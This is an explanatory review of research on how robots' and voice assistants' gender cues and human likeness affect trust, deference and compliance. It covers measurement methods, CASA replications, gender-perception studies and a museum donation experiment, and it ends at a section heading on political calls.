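# How Gendered and Humanlike Robots and Assistants Affect Trust and Deference

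## What trust, deference and embodiment mean, and how they are measured

A social robot is a machine that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. Museums, hospitals and schools have tried them as guides, receptionists and tutors. Voice assistants such as Alexa do some of the same work without a body. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have studied whether people respond to these machines partly as they respond to one another, and whether a voice, face or body therefore changes how likely people are to believe a machine and do what it asks.

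Researchers disagree on whether a social robot needs a body. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, collected some definitions that require a physical machine with moving parts and others that include chatbots and voice assistants. For clarity, "robot" here means the physical machine, and "embodied assistant" means the wider class of AI systems that people interact with through a physical body, an animated body or a voice. A robot is physically present when it is in the room with the person, not on a screen. Human likeness is how closely a machine resembles a person in looks, voice or behaviour, whereas anthropomorphism is the act of attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to it. A gender cue is a design feature, such as voice pitch, a name or a face, that leads people to see a machine as male or female. Machines with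 such cues are called male-presenting or female-presenting.

The experiments often use the same few robots. NAO, from the French company Aldebaran, is a walking humanoid about as tall as a toddler. Pepper, a larger robot from the same company, rolls on wheels and carries a tablet on its chest. Furhat is a tabletop head with an animated face projected from inside, so an experimenter can change its apparent sex or age in seconds. Baxter is a two-armed factory robot with a screen where a head would be. Often a hidden operator chooses what the robot says while participants believe it acts by itself, a set-up researchers call "Wizard of Oz".

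### Trust, and behaviour that looks like trust

Two definitions of trust are dominant in the field. One treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The other treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one may not be able to monitor or control. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that both definitions require the person to have something to lose. Roughly, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain.

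Many studies are less precise than this about what trust means. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 articles. Ten did not define trust, and about as many wrote their own definitions.

Several kinds of behaviour resemble trust but differ from it. Reliance is acting on a machine's output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Compliance is doing what a machine asks or instructs; *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* adds the condition that the person was free to refuse. Deference is following a machine over one's own judgement or wishes. Overtrust is trusting or relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants.

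Suppose a robot at a hospital entrance tells a visitor to take the left-hand corridor for blood tests. She thinks the clinic is on the right, and she has just heard the robot give someone else a wrong answer. She goes left anyway, because a queue is forming behind her and she feels silly arguing with a robot in public. She has complied with the robot, relied on it and deferred to it, even though she distrusts it. Another visitor also turns left, but he has no idea where the clinic is. He has complied and relied but not deferred, because he had no judgement of his own to give up. A third visitor might sincerely call the robot trustworthy and still check with a nurse, which is trust without reliance. Whether any of them overtrusts the robot depends on how often it is right, which none of them knows.

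Some researchers nevertheless treat compliance as an observable sign of trust, but people also comply for other reasons. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in a scientific study, a motive that people in a hospital corridor would not have.

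### Ways of measuring trust

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well statements about having faith in the system applied. They also rated how trustworthy, good, truthful, unbiased and honest the robot was. The statements concern what a person expects to do when unsure, while the adjectives are closer to a judgement of character, so two trust scores from the same session may not rise and fall together. Scores are even harder to compare across studies, because nine of the 34 articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed used questions written for that study, and only seven relied on a validated scale alone.

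Behavioural measures record what people do. One is the switching rate, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their own answer for the machine's. If a robot disagrees 20 times and the person switches 7 times, the rate is 35%. In *The black sheep effect*, participants played a shell game, gave an answer, sometimes heard a robot disagree, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters labelled the switching rate "trust", though it is closer to deference as defined above.

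Experiments on authority tend to measure deference by time. A robot tells a participant to continue a dull task, and the experimenter records how many minutes pass before the participant quits. The length of the session caps the score, so someone who would have continued for hours gets the same score as someone who was about to quit when the session ended.

The amount of money a participant gives can measure trust or compliance, depending on the task. In an investment game, a participant receives, say, €10 and may send any part of it to a robot partner. The experimenter multiplies the sum sent, and the robot returns an amount set by its program. Participants can lose the money they send, so the amount is a reasonable measure of trust. When a robot asks for a donation to charity, the amount measures compliance, though a generous person may donate without having any opinion of the robot.

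For numerical judgements there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice they receive. If a person guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, a robot suggests 300, and the person settles on 240, the weight of advice is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4, meaning that the person moved 40% of the way towards the robot's suggestion. A value of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, and it gives a value below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. A group average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.4 may come from everyone moving 40% of the way or from four people in ten copying the robot while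 the rest ignore it.

Whether a high weight shows overtrust depends on how accurate the robot is compared with the person. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates works best, which means a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the guesser above, with a weight of 0.4, relied on the robot slightly too little, but that weight was far too high if the robot's number was random.

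### Why words and actions disagree

People's answers to trust questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. In *Humans vs. Robots*, researchers tracked where participants looked while a human or a robot pointed at things, then asked how much they trusted that human or robot. The trust scores showed no relation to how much participants had used the pointing. Noisy measurement can produce a null result like this one, but there are also good reasons to expect reported trust and behaviour to differ.

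Questionnaires and behaviour can give different pictures of trust for several reasons. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* notes that a questionnaire either interrupts the task or comes after it, when memory and bias can distort the answer. Behaviour also has causes besides trust, such as hurry, embarrassment or the effort of working out an answer alone, and people may not know why they acted as they did. So we can't tell from questionnaire scores alone whether anyone would follow the robot, or from obedience alone why they did. Of the 21 studies that McKenna and colleagues pooled, nine used only questionnaires, three used only behaviour, and nine used both.

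How participants meet the robot matters for similar reasons. With pictures or videos, a researcher can recruit hundreds of people online and change one gender cue while holding everything else fixed. But people looking at a photograph of a robot risk nothing, so their answers mostly predict how much they would trust it. A study with a live robot can give participants something to lose, but it tends to have a small sample and technical problems, and participants may be reacting to the excitement of meeting a robot for the first time.

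It is unclear how much the format in which people meet a robot changes the results. *Virtual reality check* cites earlier evidence that people trust a robot in the room more than one on a screen. It compared people who met a museum service robot in the real world, in virtual reality or in a game-like version on a screen, and predicted that the screen group would differ from the other two. Neither trust nor engagement differed between the settings.

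### Effect size and statistical power

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by converting the results into effect sizes. The most common effect size is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people rate a robot with a face at 4.9 on average and a faceless one at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.5 means that about 69% of the people who saw the robot with a face rated it above the faceless group's average. That figure would be 58% if d were 0.2, and 50% if there were no effect.

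Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. When planning the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) calculated that an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.5 required 128 people, 64 in each group. By the same calculation, detecting d = 0.2 would require nearly 800. With ten people per group, which was once common, the chance of detecting d = 0.5 is under one in five. With groups this small, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is above roughly 0.9, so any published positive result will exaggerate a modest effect.

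McKenna and colleagues screened 5,309 abstracts for their meta-analysis and found 21 usable studies, which yielded 36 comparisons. After removing four extreme results, they found a pooled effect on trust of g = 0.33 (g is d with a small correction), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.47. With those results included, the effect was 0.36. The comparisons include a robot with a good reputation against one with a bad reputation, a learning algorithm against a fixed one, and a robot against a tablet, so the pooled figure is not the effect of making a robot humanlike. A new study's true effect would probably fall between −0.12 and 0.78, so the next design feature tested could plausibly do nothing or quite a lot.

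The meta-analysis also grouped studies by what made the person vulnerable. The pooled effect was 0.49 where people depended on a robot of uncertain competence, about 0.26 both where the robot asked for personal information and in games with money at risk, and 0.13 near a large, heavy robot. Only the 0.49 differed reliably from zero, and the paper concludes that designers should concentrate on performance. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because a direct test found no significant difference between the categories (p = 0.53) and the figure for heavy robots rests on three comparisons.

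### Do people apply social rules to computers?

Much of this research starts from a claim that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford made in the 1990s, known as "computers are social actors" or CASA. They held that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that the computer is a person. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious and effortful belief. On their account, human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so anything that gives similar signals triggers the same responses. They reported such responses in studies of politeness, teamwork and gender stereotypes about voices.

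The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented facts about American culture, tested the participant on them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one in another room, or on paper. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, an effect size (d) of about 1.6, though each group had only ten people. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that participants denied in interviews that they had been polite to the computer, as the theory predicts.

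Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper condition. Both groups gave an average of 5.7 (d = −0.03). With that many people, the result rules out an effect close to the original size, but the experiment would miss an effect of d = 0.2 about four times in five. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may now assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they may have been polite in both rooms.

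Heyselaar attributes the result to novelty, arguing that people treat a technology socially while it is new and then stop. Studies in which children's early gains from robot tutors faded within three weeks fit that pattern. Alternatively, the 1994 effect may always have been small or absent, and a tiny sample may have inflated it. The replication alone cannot separate the two explanations. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but did find one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, which gives the novelty explanation some support. But if familiarity alone explained the result, one would expect the effect to keep growing with age instead of standing out in people in their forties.

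Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) offered a different revision in *Building a Stronger CASA*. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains it, people who deal with machines often enough develop "human-media" scripts, which gradually replace the ones they use with other humans. On this view, someone might bark orders at a voice assistant yet believe its weather forecast, and would do both automatically, without drawing on how they treat people.

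Anthropomorphism is another rival explanation, and it predicts that social responses grow with human likeness. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* supports this prediction. Participants divided blame between a superior and a subordinate humanlike agent much as people do between an employer and an employee, but rank made no significant difference with computer-like agents. The original theory was based on a faceless desktop computer and did not depend on humanlike cues.

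Other recent tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found results consistent with the theory for people's unreflective sense of having caused an outcome, but noted that nobody expects people to treat computers exactly like humans every time. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* was a near-replication of a 2019 study on giving chatbots a more human writing style. It confirmed part of the original result, with generally smaller effects.

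There is disagreement about whether robots still count as new, and the answer affects how to interpret almost every laboratory result. Most participants in robot experiments interact with the robot once, for less than an hour. If they are polite or obedient because of the novelty, the results overstate how polite or obedient people will be after living with a robot for a year.

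## How people come to see a robot as male or female

A robot has no sex, so any gender it seems to have comes from its designers or from the people who meet it. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2023) distinguishes between encoding and decoding gender. Designers encode it when they give a robot a deep voice, long eyelashes or the name Mary, and users decode it when they take the robot for a "he" or a "she", often without noticing.

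People can decode a gender in a robot even when its designers encoded none. In an earlier version of the review, Perugia and Lisy (2022) describe encoding as optional but decoding as spontaneous. They give the example of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner that people gender even though it has no face or limbs. Users may also decode something the designers never intended. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, note that people may see Pepper as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West, partly because the marketing differs by country.

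### The cues

Perugia and Lisy reviewed experiments in which researchers presented the same humanoid robot in at least two genders. Voice was the most common cue, used in 28 studies, nine of which changed nothing else. The best-known acoustic difference between male and female voices is fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. People tend to hear a voice at about 110 Hz as male and one at about 210 Hz as female. But most researchers used the default male and female voices in a commercial speech program. Those voices may also differ in accent or speaking style, so an apparent effect of gender could come from another difference between the voices.

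Sixteen studies used names to signal gender, usually together with a voice. Pairs such as Nero and Nera or John and Joan differ in almost nothing but gender. Pronouns can be enough with few other cues. Rea and colleagues (2015) called their robot Taylor in both conditions and changed little besides "he" and "she", but this still shifted how people rated its gender.

Six studies changed the robot's face. The female-presenting faces typically had thinner eyebrows, rosier cheeks and redder lips, and the faces usually came from the robot's manufacturer. Two studies changed the hair, and a handful used clothes or colour, such as a man's hat versus pink earmuffs, or a blue bow tie versus a pink ribbon. Props like these can let participants guess what the experiment is about.

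Body shape can make a robot seem male or female even in a drawing. Bernotat and colleagues gave their male-presenting robot a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.9. The female-presenting version had a ratio of 0.5 and shoulders 80% as wide as the male version's. Touch may also convey gender. Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, describes an experiment in which a robot reproduced the recorded handshakes of men and women, and 36 participants could tell the sex of the original person.

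Comparing two studies gives some accidental evidence that colour also affects whether people see a robot as male or female. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots* (Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch, 2023), participants saw pictures of robots in shades of grey and rated one called eNuvo as male. Raters in another study saw eNuvo in its original metallic pink and rated it as feminine. Colour probably explains the difference, although the two studies also used different rating scales and raters from different countries.

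Researchers often assume that participants see a robot's gender as intended. Of the 35 papers that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, only 19 (54%) tested this statistically. Three more asked participants but ran no test, and 13 didn't check at all. Recent work has the same problem. Seaborn and colleagues assessed the full text of 191 papers from 2014 to 2024 and excluded 54 for changing an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it.

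Of the 19 papers that tested whether their gender cues worked, 15 reported full success. But "success" only means that participants rated the two robots differently. In a study by Ghazali and colleagues, participants rated the female-presenting robot 6.07 and the male-presenting one 5.50 on a scale from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine). The difference was significant, yet participants put both robots on the feminine side. In work by Powers and colleagues, 73% of participants misjudged the gender of a robot with a dampened female voice, and 70% gave it a male name.

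### Robots without gender cues

Widder concluded from 46 studies that people see robots as male by default. Only 1% of one group of participants chose a female name for a robot with no humanlike features. Older adults who drew a robot mostly drew a male or neutral one. In a hospital, women and lower-status men called a delivery-style robot "he", though nothing about it suggested a sex. Higher-status men tended to regard it as a genderless machine.

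Some of this evidence is weak because it concerns a single robot. Jung and colleagues (2016) showed 144 undergraduates a robot with a hat, with earmuffs or with neither, and the students saw the plain version as male. The researchers inferred that robots are male by default but, as Widder objects, the result shows only that people saw that particular robot as male. The hat's effect is also unclear from the reviews, since Widder reports that it made the robot seem more male than the plain version, while Perugia and Lisy report that it made the robot seem less male.

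ROBO-GAP is a public dataset of ratings for 251 robots with some humanlike features. For the dataset, 153 Italian participants each looked at about 50 pictures and rated masculinity, femininity and gender neutrality on separate scales. *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), by Perugia, Guidi and colleagues, reports that the vast majority of the robots were seen as neutral or masculine. Legs and torsos made a robot seem more masculine, whereas eyelashes and clothing made it seem more feminine. So a humanlike body alone tends to look male, and designers usually have to add something to make a robot look female. No robot was seen as androgynous, and Eindhoven University of Technology's *How feminist do robots need to be?* (2022) raises the question of whether designers don't build androgynous robots or people can't see robots as androgynous.

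Roesler and colleagues tested whether a robot's human likeness is linked to the gender people see in it. They chose 15 robots without obvious gender cues, five at each of three levels of human likeness, and 82 people rated each one from 0 (male) to 100 (female). The least humanlike robots averaged 47.8, the middle group 44.5 and the most humanlike 34.4. Ten of the 15 robots, including all five of the most humanlike, scored significantly below 50, and none scored significantly above 50.

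Those scores probably overstate how male the robots seemed. Someone who thinks a robot is mostly neutral but slightly masculine can only move the slider towards "male". Several robots that scored as male on this scale were neutral in ROBO-GAP, where raters could give neutrality its own score. When people can answer freely, most avoid gender. In a second study, Roesler and colleagues asked 111 Germans to name four robots that earlier raters had seen as neutral. About 49% of the names were functional, such as "power arm", and 29% were nicknames. Only 17% were male and 4% female. This suggests that people mostly think of a machine-like robot as a thing, and usually make it male when they do give it a gender. The male default is stronger for robots that look more human.

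The evidence that language explains the default is weak. The German word for robot is grammatically masculine, but German speakers didn't rate the 15 robots as significantly more male than English speakers did (p = 0.08, with 41 people in each group). In the naming study, the researchers referred to the robots with a masculine, feminine or neuter noun, and the gender ratings were almost identical across the three groups. Male names made up roughly 24% of the names after the masculine noun, 16% after the feminine and 12% after the neuter, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). That p-value is somewhat too low, because the test treated all 444 names as independent although each person supplied four.

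Evidence is mixed on whether a robot's job affects the gender people give it. Seaborn and colleagues list a machine's role or occupation among the things that can lead people to gender it, and housework may have done this for the Roomba. In a 2008 study that Widder describes, owners gave their vacuum cleaners female names as often as male ones, a much higher share of female names than robots usually get. But Roesler and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people imagined robots in industrial, service or social work. Most participants saw the robots as functional or neutral, and those who assigned a gender chose male more often in all three settings, even though care work is stereotypically female.

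A robot or assistant may also need to seem at least somewhat human before its gender matters to people. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes the male default for AI agents as robust, but cites evidence that gender stereotypes often don't appear when the cues are weak, as in a text-only chat.

### Do neutral robots and voices seem neutral?

Few researchers have tried to build a gender-neutral robot, and those who have tried have struggled to show that they succeeded. In 89% of the studies that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, the robots were only male- or female-presenting. Paetzel and colleagues (2016) gave the robot Furhat a male, a female and a neutral face, and found no significant difference in perceived gender between the neutral face and the male one. People attributed a gender to Furhat's head even when the researchers projected no face onto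 it. A student in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025) said that what people consider gender-neutral "often skews masculine".

Combining contradictory gender cues may be a better way to make a robot seem neutral than leaving cues out. In a second experiment, with 106 participants who were mostly children, Paetzel and colleagues paired a male face with a female voice and the reverse. The two combinations differed in how feminine they seemed but not in how masculine. Perugia and Lisy consider this close to a successful neutral robot, though "ambiguous" might be a better word, since each robot had strong male and female cues.

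Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, studied assistant voices designed to be ambiguous in gender. Listeners who thought of the topic as more male or more female tended to hear the voice the same way, and younger listeners tended to hear it as more male. People may use the topic to judge the gender of an ambiguous voice. But a listener who has already decided that the speaker is a man might then see the topic as masculine, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

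An average rating can't establish that a voice is gender-neutral. Suppose 100 people rate a voice from 1 (male) to 7 (female) and the mean is 4. All of them may have heard a voice with no gender, or 50 may have heard a man and 50 a woman. In the second case, each listener may apply whatever stereotypes they hold about men or women. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity help, because a neutral voice should score low on both. Even so, asking about a robot's gender may prompt people to assign one they hadn't thought of, and *Mind the Context!* reports that the design of the questionnaire can change which gender they assign. Neutral design is a common recommendation, but there is little evidence so far that designers can reliably achieve it.

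### How much a robot's gender changes

Perugia and Lisy's review is also the broadest summary of the effects of changing a robot's gender. It covers 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants. About two-thirds of the papers used a physical robot, and the rest used videos or pictures. Together, the papers measured 132 outcomes, from how likeable the robot seemed to how much money people gave it.

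The robot's gender had a main effect on 22 of the 132 outcomes (17%), meaning the male-presenting and female-presenting versions differed on average across all participants. It had an interaction effect on 32 (24%), meaning the difference depended on something else, such as the participant's own gender or the robot's task.

The main effects mostly followed stereotypes. People described female-presenting robots as more communal (warm and caring) and male-presenting ones as more agentic (assertive and in control), and judged each better suited to tasks associated with that gender. They also smiled more at female-presenting robots and, in two studies, gave them more money. A robot's apparent gender had no main effect on any of the 15 measures of liking, the 10 of competence, the 8 of acceptance or the 3 of credibility. People trusted female-presenting robots more in two papers and less in another.

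Chance alone is a poor explanation for the 22 significant results among the 132 effects. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of an effect that doesn't exist still comes out significant one time in 20. If none of the 132 effects were real and all the tests were independent, we'd expect 132 × 0.05 = 6.6 significant results, and the count would rarely exceed 12.

This comparison is only rough because the tests were not independent. Participants in one study usually answered several related questions, and someone who finds a robot warm will probably also call it friendly, so false positives tend to occur together. The expected number of false positives is still 6.6, but a count far above that is less surprising than it would be if the tests were independent.

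Publication bias matters more. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers may leave out measures that showed no effect, so the 132 outcomes are probably a favourable selection. Chance alone would produce 22 significant results in 440 tests (22 / 0.05), which would require 308 unpublished null results. That seems like a lot for a field this size, but a smaller number of missing results would still mean that the true rate is well below 17%. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one also push the false-positive rate above 5%.

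Other problems make real effects harder to find. Nearly half the papers never tested whether their cues worked, and a robot's gender can't have an effect if nobody noticed it. Most samples were also small, with a median of about 80 participants. With 40 in each group, a study has about a one in seven chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). If gender had a small effect on liking, fifteen such studies would all miss it roughly 10% of the time. If the effect were medium-sized (d = 0.5), the chance of 15 misses would be close to zero. The null results on liking are therefore good evidence against a consistent medium-sized effect, but they don't rule out a small one. The three null results on credibility are very weak evidence against an effect of either size.

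The 32 interactions deserve more suspicion than the main effects. A researcher can test whether the effect of a robot's gender depends on the participant's gender, the task, the robot's apparent age and so on, so each outcome has several chances to show an interaction. With three tests per outcome, chance alone would produce an interaction on about 19 of the 132 outcomes. Half of the 32 involved the participant's gender, with people responding better to a robot of their own gender on eight outcomes and to one of the other gender on eight. This is roughly what one would expect if matching the robot's gender to the participant's had no general effect. Children may be an exception, since they mostly played more with a robot of their own gender and stood closer to it.

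In Powers and Kiesler (2006), the effect of a robot's gender depended on how old it seemed. The study showed 98 people a video of a robot giving health advice, with a male or female voice and either a childlike or an adult appearance. Everyone who saw the childlike male-presenting robot said they would follow its advice, as did 91% of those who saw the adult male-presenting or the childlike female-presenting one, but only 50% of those who saw the adult female-presenting one. If the groups were equal, each had about 24 people, so the gap between 91% and 50% is about ten people. Participants only said what they would do, with nothing at stake. The study's gender check was also only partly successful, so some participants may not have heard the voice as the gender the researchers intended.

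Perugia and Lisy conclude that giving a robot a gender encourages stereotyping without improving the interaction. The evidence for stereotyping is limited. The findings on communal traits, agentic traits and task suitability come from three papers with a total of 250 participants, all of whom looked at pictures. Someone who sees only a drawing of a robot with narrow shoulders has little else to judge it by, and may rely on stereotypes that they would drop after a few minutes of conversation with it. One of the three papers was a replication of another, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

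Later studies give the stereotyping result some further support. Perugia and Lisy summarised five more papers from 2021 and 2022 but did not fully code them. In one, the apparent gender of the robot Furhat affected how agentic people thought it was, but not how communal. Another found no effect on trustworthiness, and results from the three on service robots tended to favour female-presenting robots or ones that matched the customer's gender. Grassini and Guidi (2026) varied a robot's body and personality together, and the body's gender still influenced which tasks people thought the robot was suited to.

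## Whether male or female robots and voices persuade better

To test whether people act differently because a machine sounds male or female, researchers have had robots and AI voices ask people for money, recommend choices and argue about politics. Ratings of a machine's warmth or competence don't show whether behavior changes. Two hypotheses recur in these studies. The opposite-sex hypothesis is that men comply more with female-presenting machines and women with male-presenting ones. The same-sex hypothesis is that people comply more with machines that present as their own sex, because people tend to be more easily persuaded by those who resemble them.

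### The Boston donation experiment

The best-known evidence for the opposite-sex hypothesis comes from a six-week study at the Museum of Science in Boston in the summer of 2008, which Siegel (2009) describes in his master's thesis, *Persuasive Robotics*. About 340 visitors met MDS, a wheeled humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall with moving eyes, eyebrows and jaw. A team member gave each visitor five $1 bills for taking part, told them the robot might ask for a donation, and left them with it in a curtained-off space. The robot explained how its sensors worked, then argued that the world's technology was unevenly distributed and that the visitor should help by giving money to the MIT Media Lab, where Siegel worked. A donation box stood between the visitor and the robot, and visitors could keep whatever they didn't give.

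Siegel compared a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the robot with 87 of these visitors, 49 men and 38 women. The only intended difference was the voice. A woman recorded the script first, and a man listened to her recording while making his own so that the timing would match. The average donations were:

| Visitors | To the female-presenting robot | To the male-presenting robot |
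|---|---|---|
| Men | $2.78 | $1.96 |
| Women | $2.47 | $2.61 |

The standard deviations were all around $2.30, so the difference is d = 0.35 for men and d = 0.06 for women, neither statistically significant. If half the men met each version, the 95% confidence interval for the men's 82-cent difference runs from about 50 cents in favour of the male-presenting robot to over $2 in favour of the female-presenting one. Most visitors gave either everything or nothing, so with about 25 men per version, four of them giving $5 instead of nothing would produce the whole difference.

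The result looks stronger when measured by how many people gave anything at all. Men gave significantly more often to the female-presenting robot (p = 0.027), while women showed no clear preference (p = 0.61). *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), the published paper with the same title as the thesis, reports the finding this way. But a significant result for men and a non-significant one for women don't establish that men and women responded differently. A direct test of that difference in the thesis was not significant (p = 0.11).

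The questionnaires fit the opposite-sex hypothesis better. Men rated the female-presenting robot as more credible and engaging, while women rated the male-presenting one higher on both. This difference between men and women was significant for credibility (p = 0.029) and engagement (p = 0.045). Trust followed the same pattern but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Most of the effect on trust came from men, who trusted the female-presenting robot significantly more (p = 0.011), while women trusted the two about equally (p = 0.55). These ratings may not be independent evidence, however. Siegel suggests that people who had just given the robot money may have rated it highly to be consistent with their donation.

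The thesis has a second measure of compliance, which the published abstract leaves out. The robot asked visitors to fill in the questionnaire, so Siegel measured how many questions they answered and how long they spent on them. In a larger group of 197 visitors, which he used to study handshakes, people answered more questions and spent more time on them after meeting the male-presenting robot (both p < 0.05 in one of his analyses). This contrasts with the donation results, in which visitors gave money more often to the female-presenting robot.

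There are two reasons to doubt that the robot's gender caused the differences in Boston. First, visitors at the questionnaire table could hear the robot, so to keep them from hearing both voices, the team used one voice for long stretches, often on separate days. Anything else that changed between those days, such as the kind of visitor or the state of the robot, could have affected the results. Second, Siegel tested 11 outcomes: seven main measures, a yes-or-no version of the donation and three components of credibility. Testing each for an effect of the robot's gender, and for an interaction with the visitor's gender, makes 22 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance alone. He found more significant results than that, but some overlap heavily, such as those for credibility as a whole and for one of its components.

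### Handshakes, distance and onlookers

Onlookers seem to have mattered more than the robot's voice. Many visitors came with family or friends, who stood at the back while the visitor talked to the robot. Near the end of some sessions, the robot offered a handshake. When it did, 97% of the 33 accompanied visitors gave something, compared with 41% of the 29 who were alone. Without a handshake, about 73% of both groups gave. MIT Media Lab's summary, *Persuasive Robotics*, concludes that people were more likely to donate if others saw them shake the robot's hand. Someone who has just shaken hands in front of their family may feel mean if they keep all the money.

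The handshake also reversed the gender pattern. Visitors gave more to the robot of the opposite sex when there was no handshake, but more to the robot of their own sex when there was one (p = 0.013). The reversal appeared only among people who were alone. Siegel points out that only six men and six women met the male-presenting robot in the handshake sessions, and that the team ran those sessions in a couple of continuous blocks. A dozen people are far too few to establish a reversal, but the result makes it harder to claim that people generally comply more with machines of the opposite sex.

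In the original comparison, the gender pattern also depended on whether participants had company. Women who were alone gave more often to the male-presenting robot, while women with companions gave more often to the female-presenting one. Men preferred the female-presenting robot when alone but showed little preference when accompanied. This three-way pattern was significant (p = 0.011), but dividing the 87 participants by their own gender, the robot's gender and whether they had company leaves only about 11 people in each group.

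In another comparison, 113 visitors stood either 1.5 metres or about 75 centimetres from the female-presenting robot. Men trusted it less when they stood close (p = 0.013), while women's trust changed little. Distance had no overall effect on donations. Men gave more than women in these sessions, which Siegel interprets as half of the opposite-sex pattern. Across the whole study, men and women gave almost exactly the same average amount, so men weren't more generous in general. But he reused some visitors from the voice comparison, so this isn't an independent replication.

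Siegel also expected people to give more to a robot that seemed to act by itself. For some of the 82 visitors in that comparison, the team pulled back the curtain to reveal the operator and explained that this person controlled the robot. These visitors gave more than the others, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). They may have felt that the request came from a person, or disliked keeping the money while a person watched.

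### Other requests, from games to sales calls

Ghazali and colleagues (2018) tested persuasion in a game in which a robot advised players on their choices. They varied the robot's gender and gave its face either upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in human faces, or downturned ones. They also measured reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone pushes them towards a choice. The robot's gender had no effect on trust, but people felt more reactance towards a robot of the opposite sex. The upturned face produced more compliance, more trust and less reactance than the downturned one.

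That study gives the same-sex hypothesis some support, but only for reactance. People reported this feeling in a questionnaire, and someone can resent advice and still take it. Ghazali and colleagues found that how much people liked the robot statistically accounted for the effects of its face on trust and reactance. This suggests that an agreeable expression matters more than whether the face is male or female, although people who trusted the robot for another reason may have liked it more as a result.

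Neuroscience News' *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices* describes two studies by hospitality researchers of robots that make recommendations to customers. In the first, the robot's gender mostly affected people with a low sense of power, meaning those who feel they have little influence over others, and the male-presenting robot persuaded them more. One of the researchers, Peng, suggested that hotels could use robots with male characteristics to sell room upgrades, and that a business might choose different gender characteristics for female and male customers.

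The second study tested whether a "cute" design could weaken the male-presenting robot's influence. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* explains that the researchers put a tablet showing a male or female face on top of Servi, a serving robot with no humanlike features. Cute facial features reduced the effect of gender. The researchers chose 156 American university students as a low-power group, because students depend on teaching staff. But students can have little formal authority and still feel powerful. And because all the participants were students, the second study can't confirm that power caused the difference in the first.

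The largest experiments on persuasive machine voices are about selling. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. No single voice worked best everywhere. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone, and its perceived age had no overall effect. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one, and plain statements worked better than questions. These effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or weekend.

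Jia and colleagues' experiments have a big advantage over the robot studies because the customers were making real decisions outside a laboratory or museum. But with that many calls, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and some combinations of voice, tone, customer and day will look best by luck. The most useful finding to compare with the Boston study is that changing a voice from male to female had no consistent effect by itself.

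### Live political phone calls

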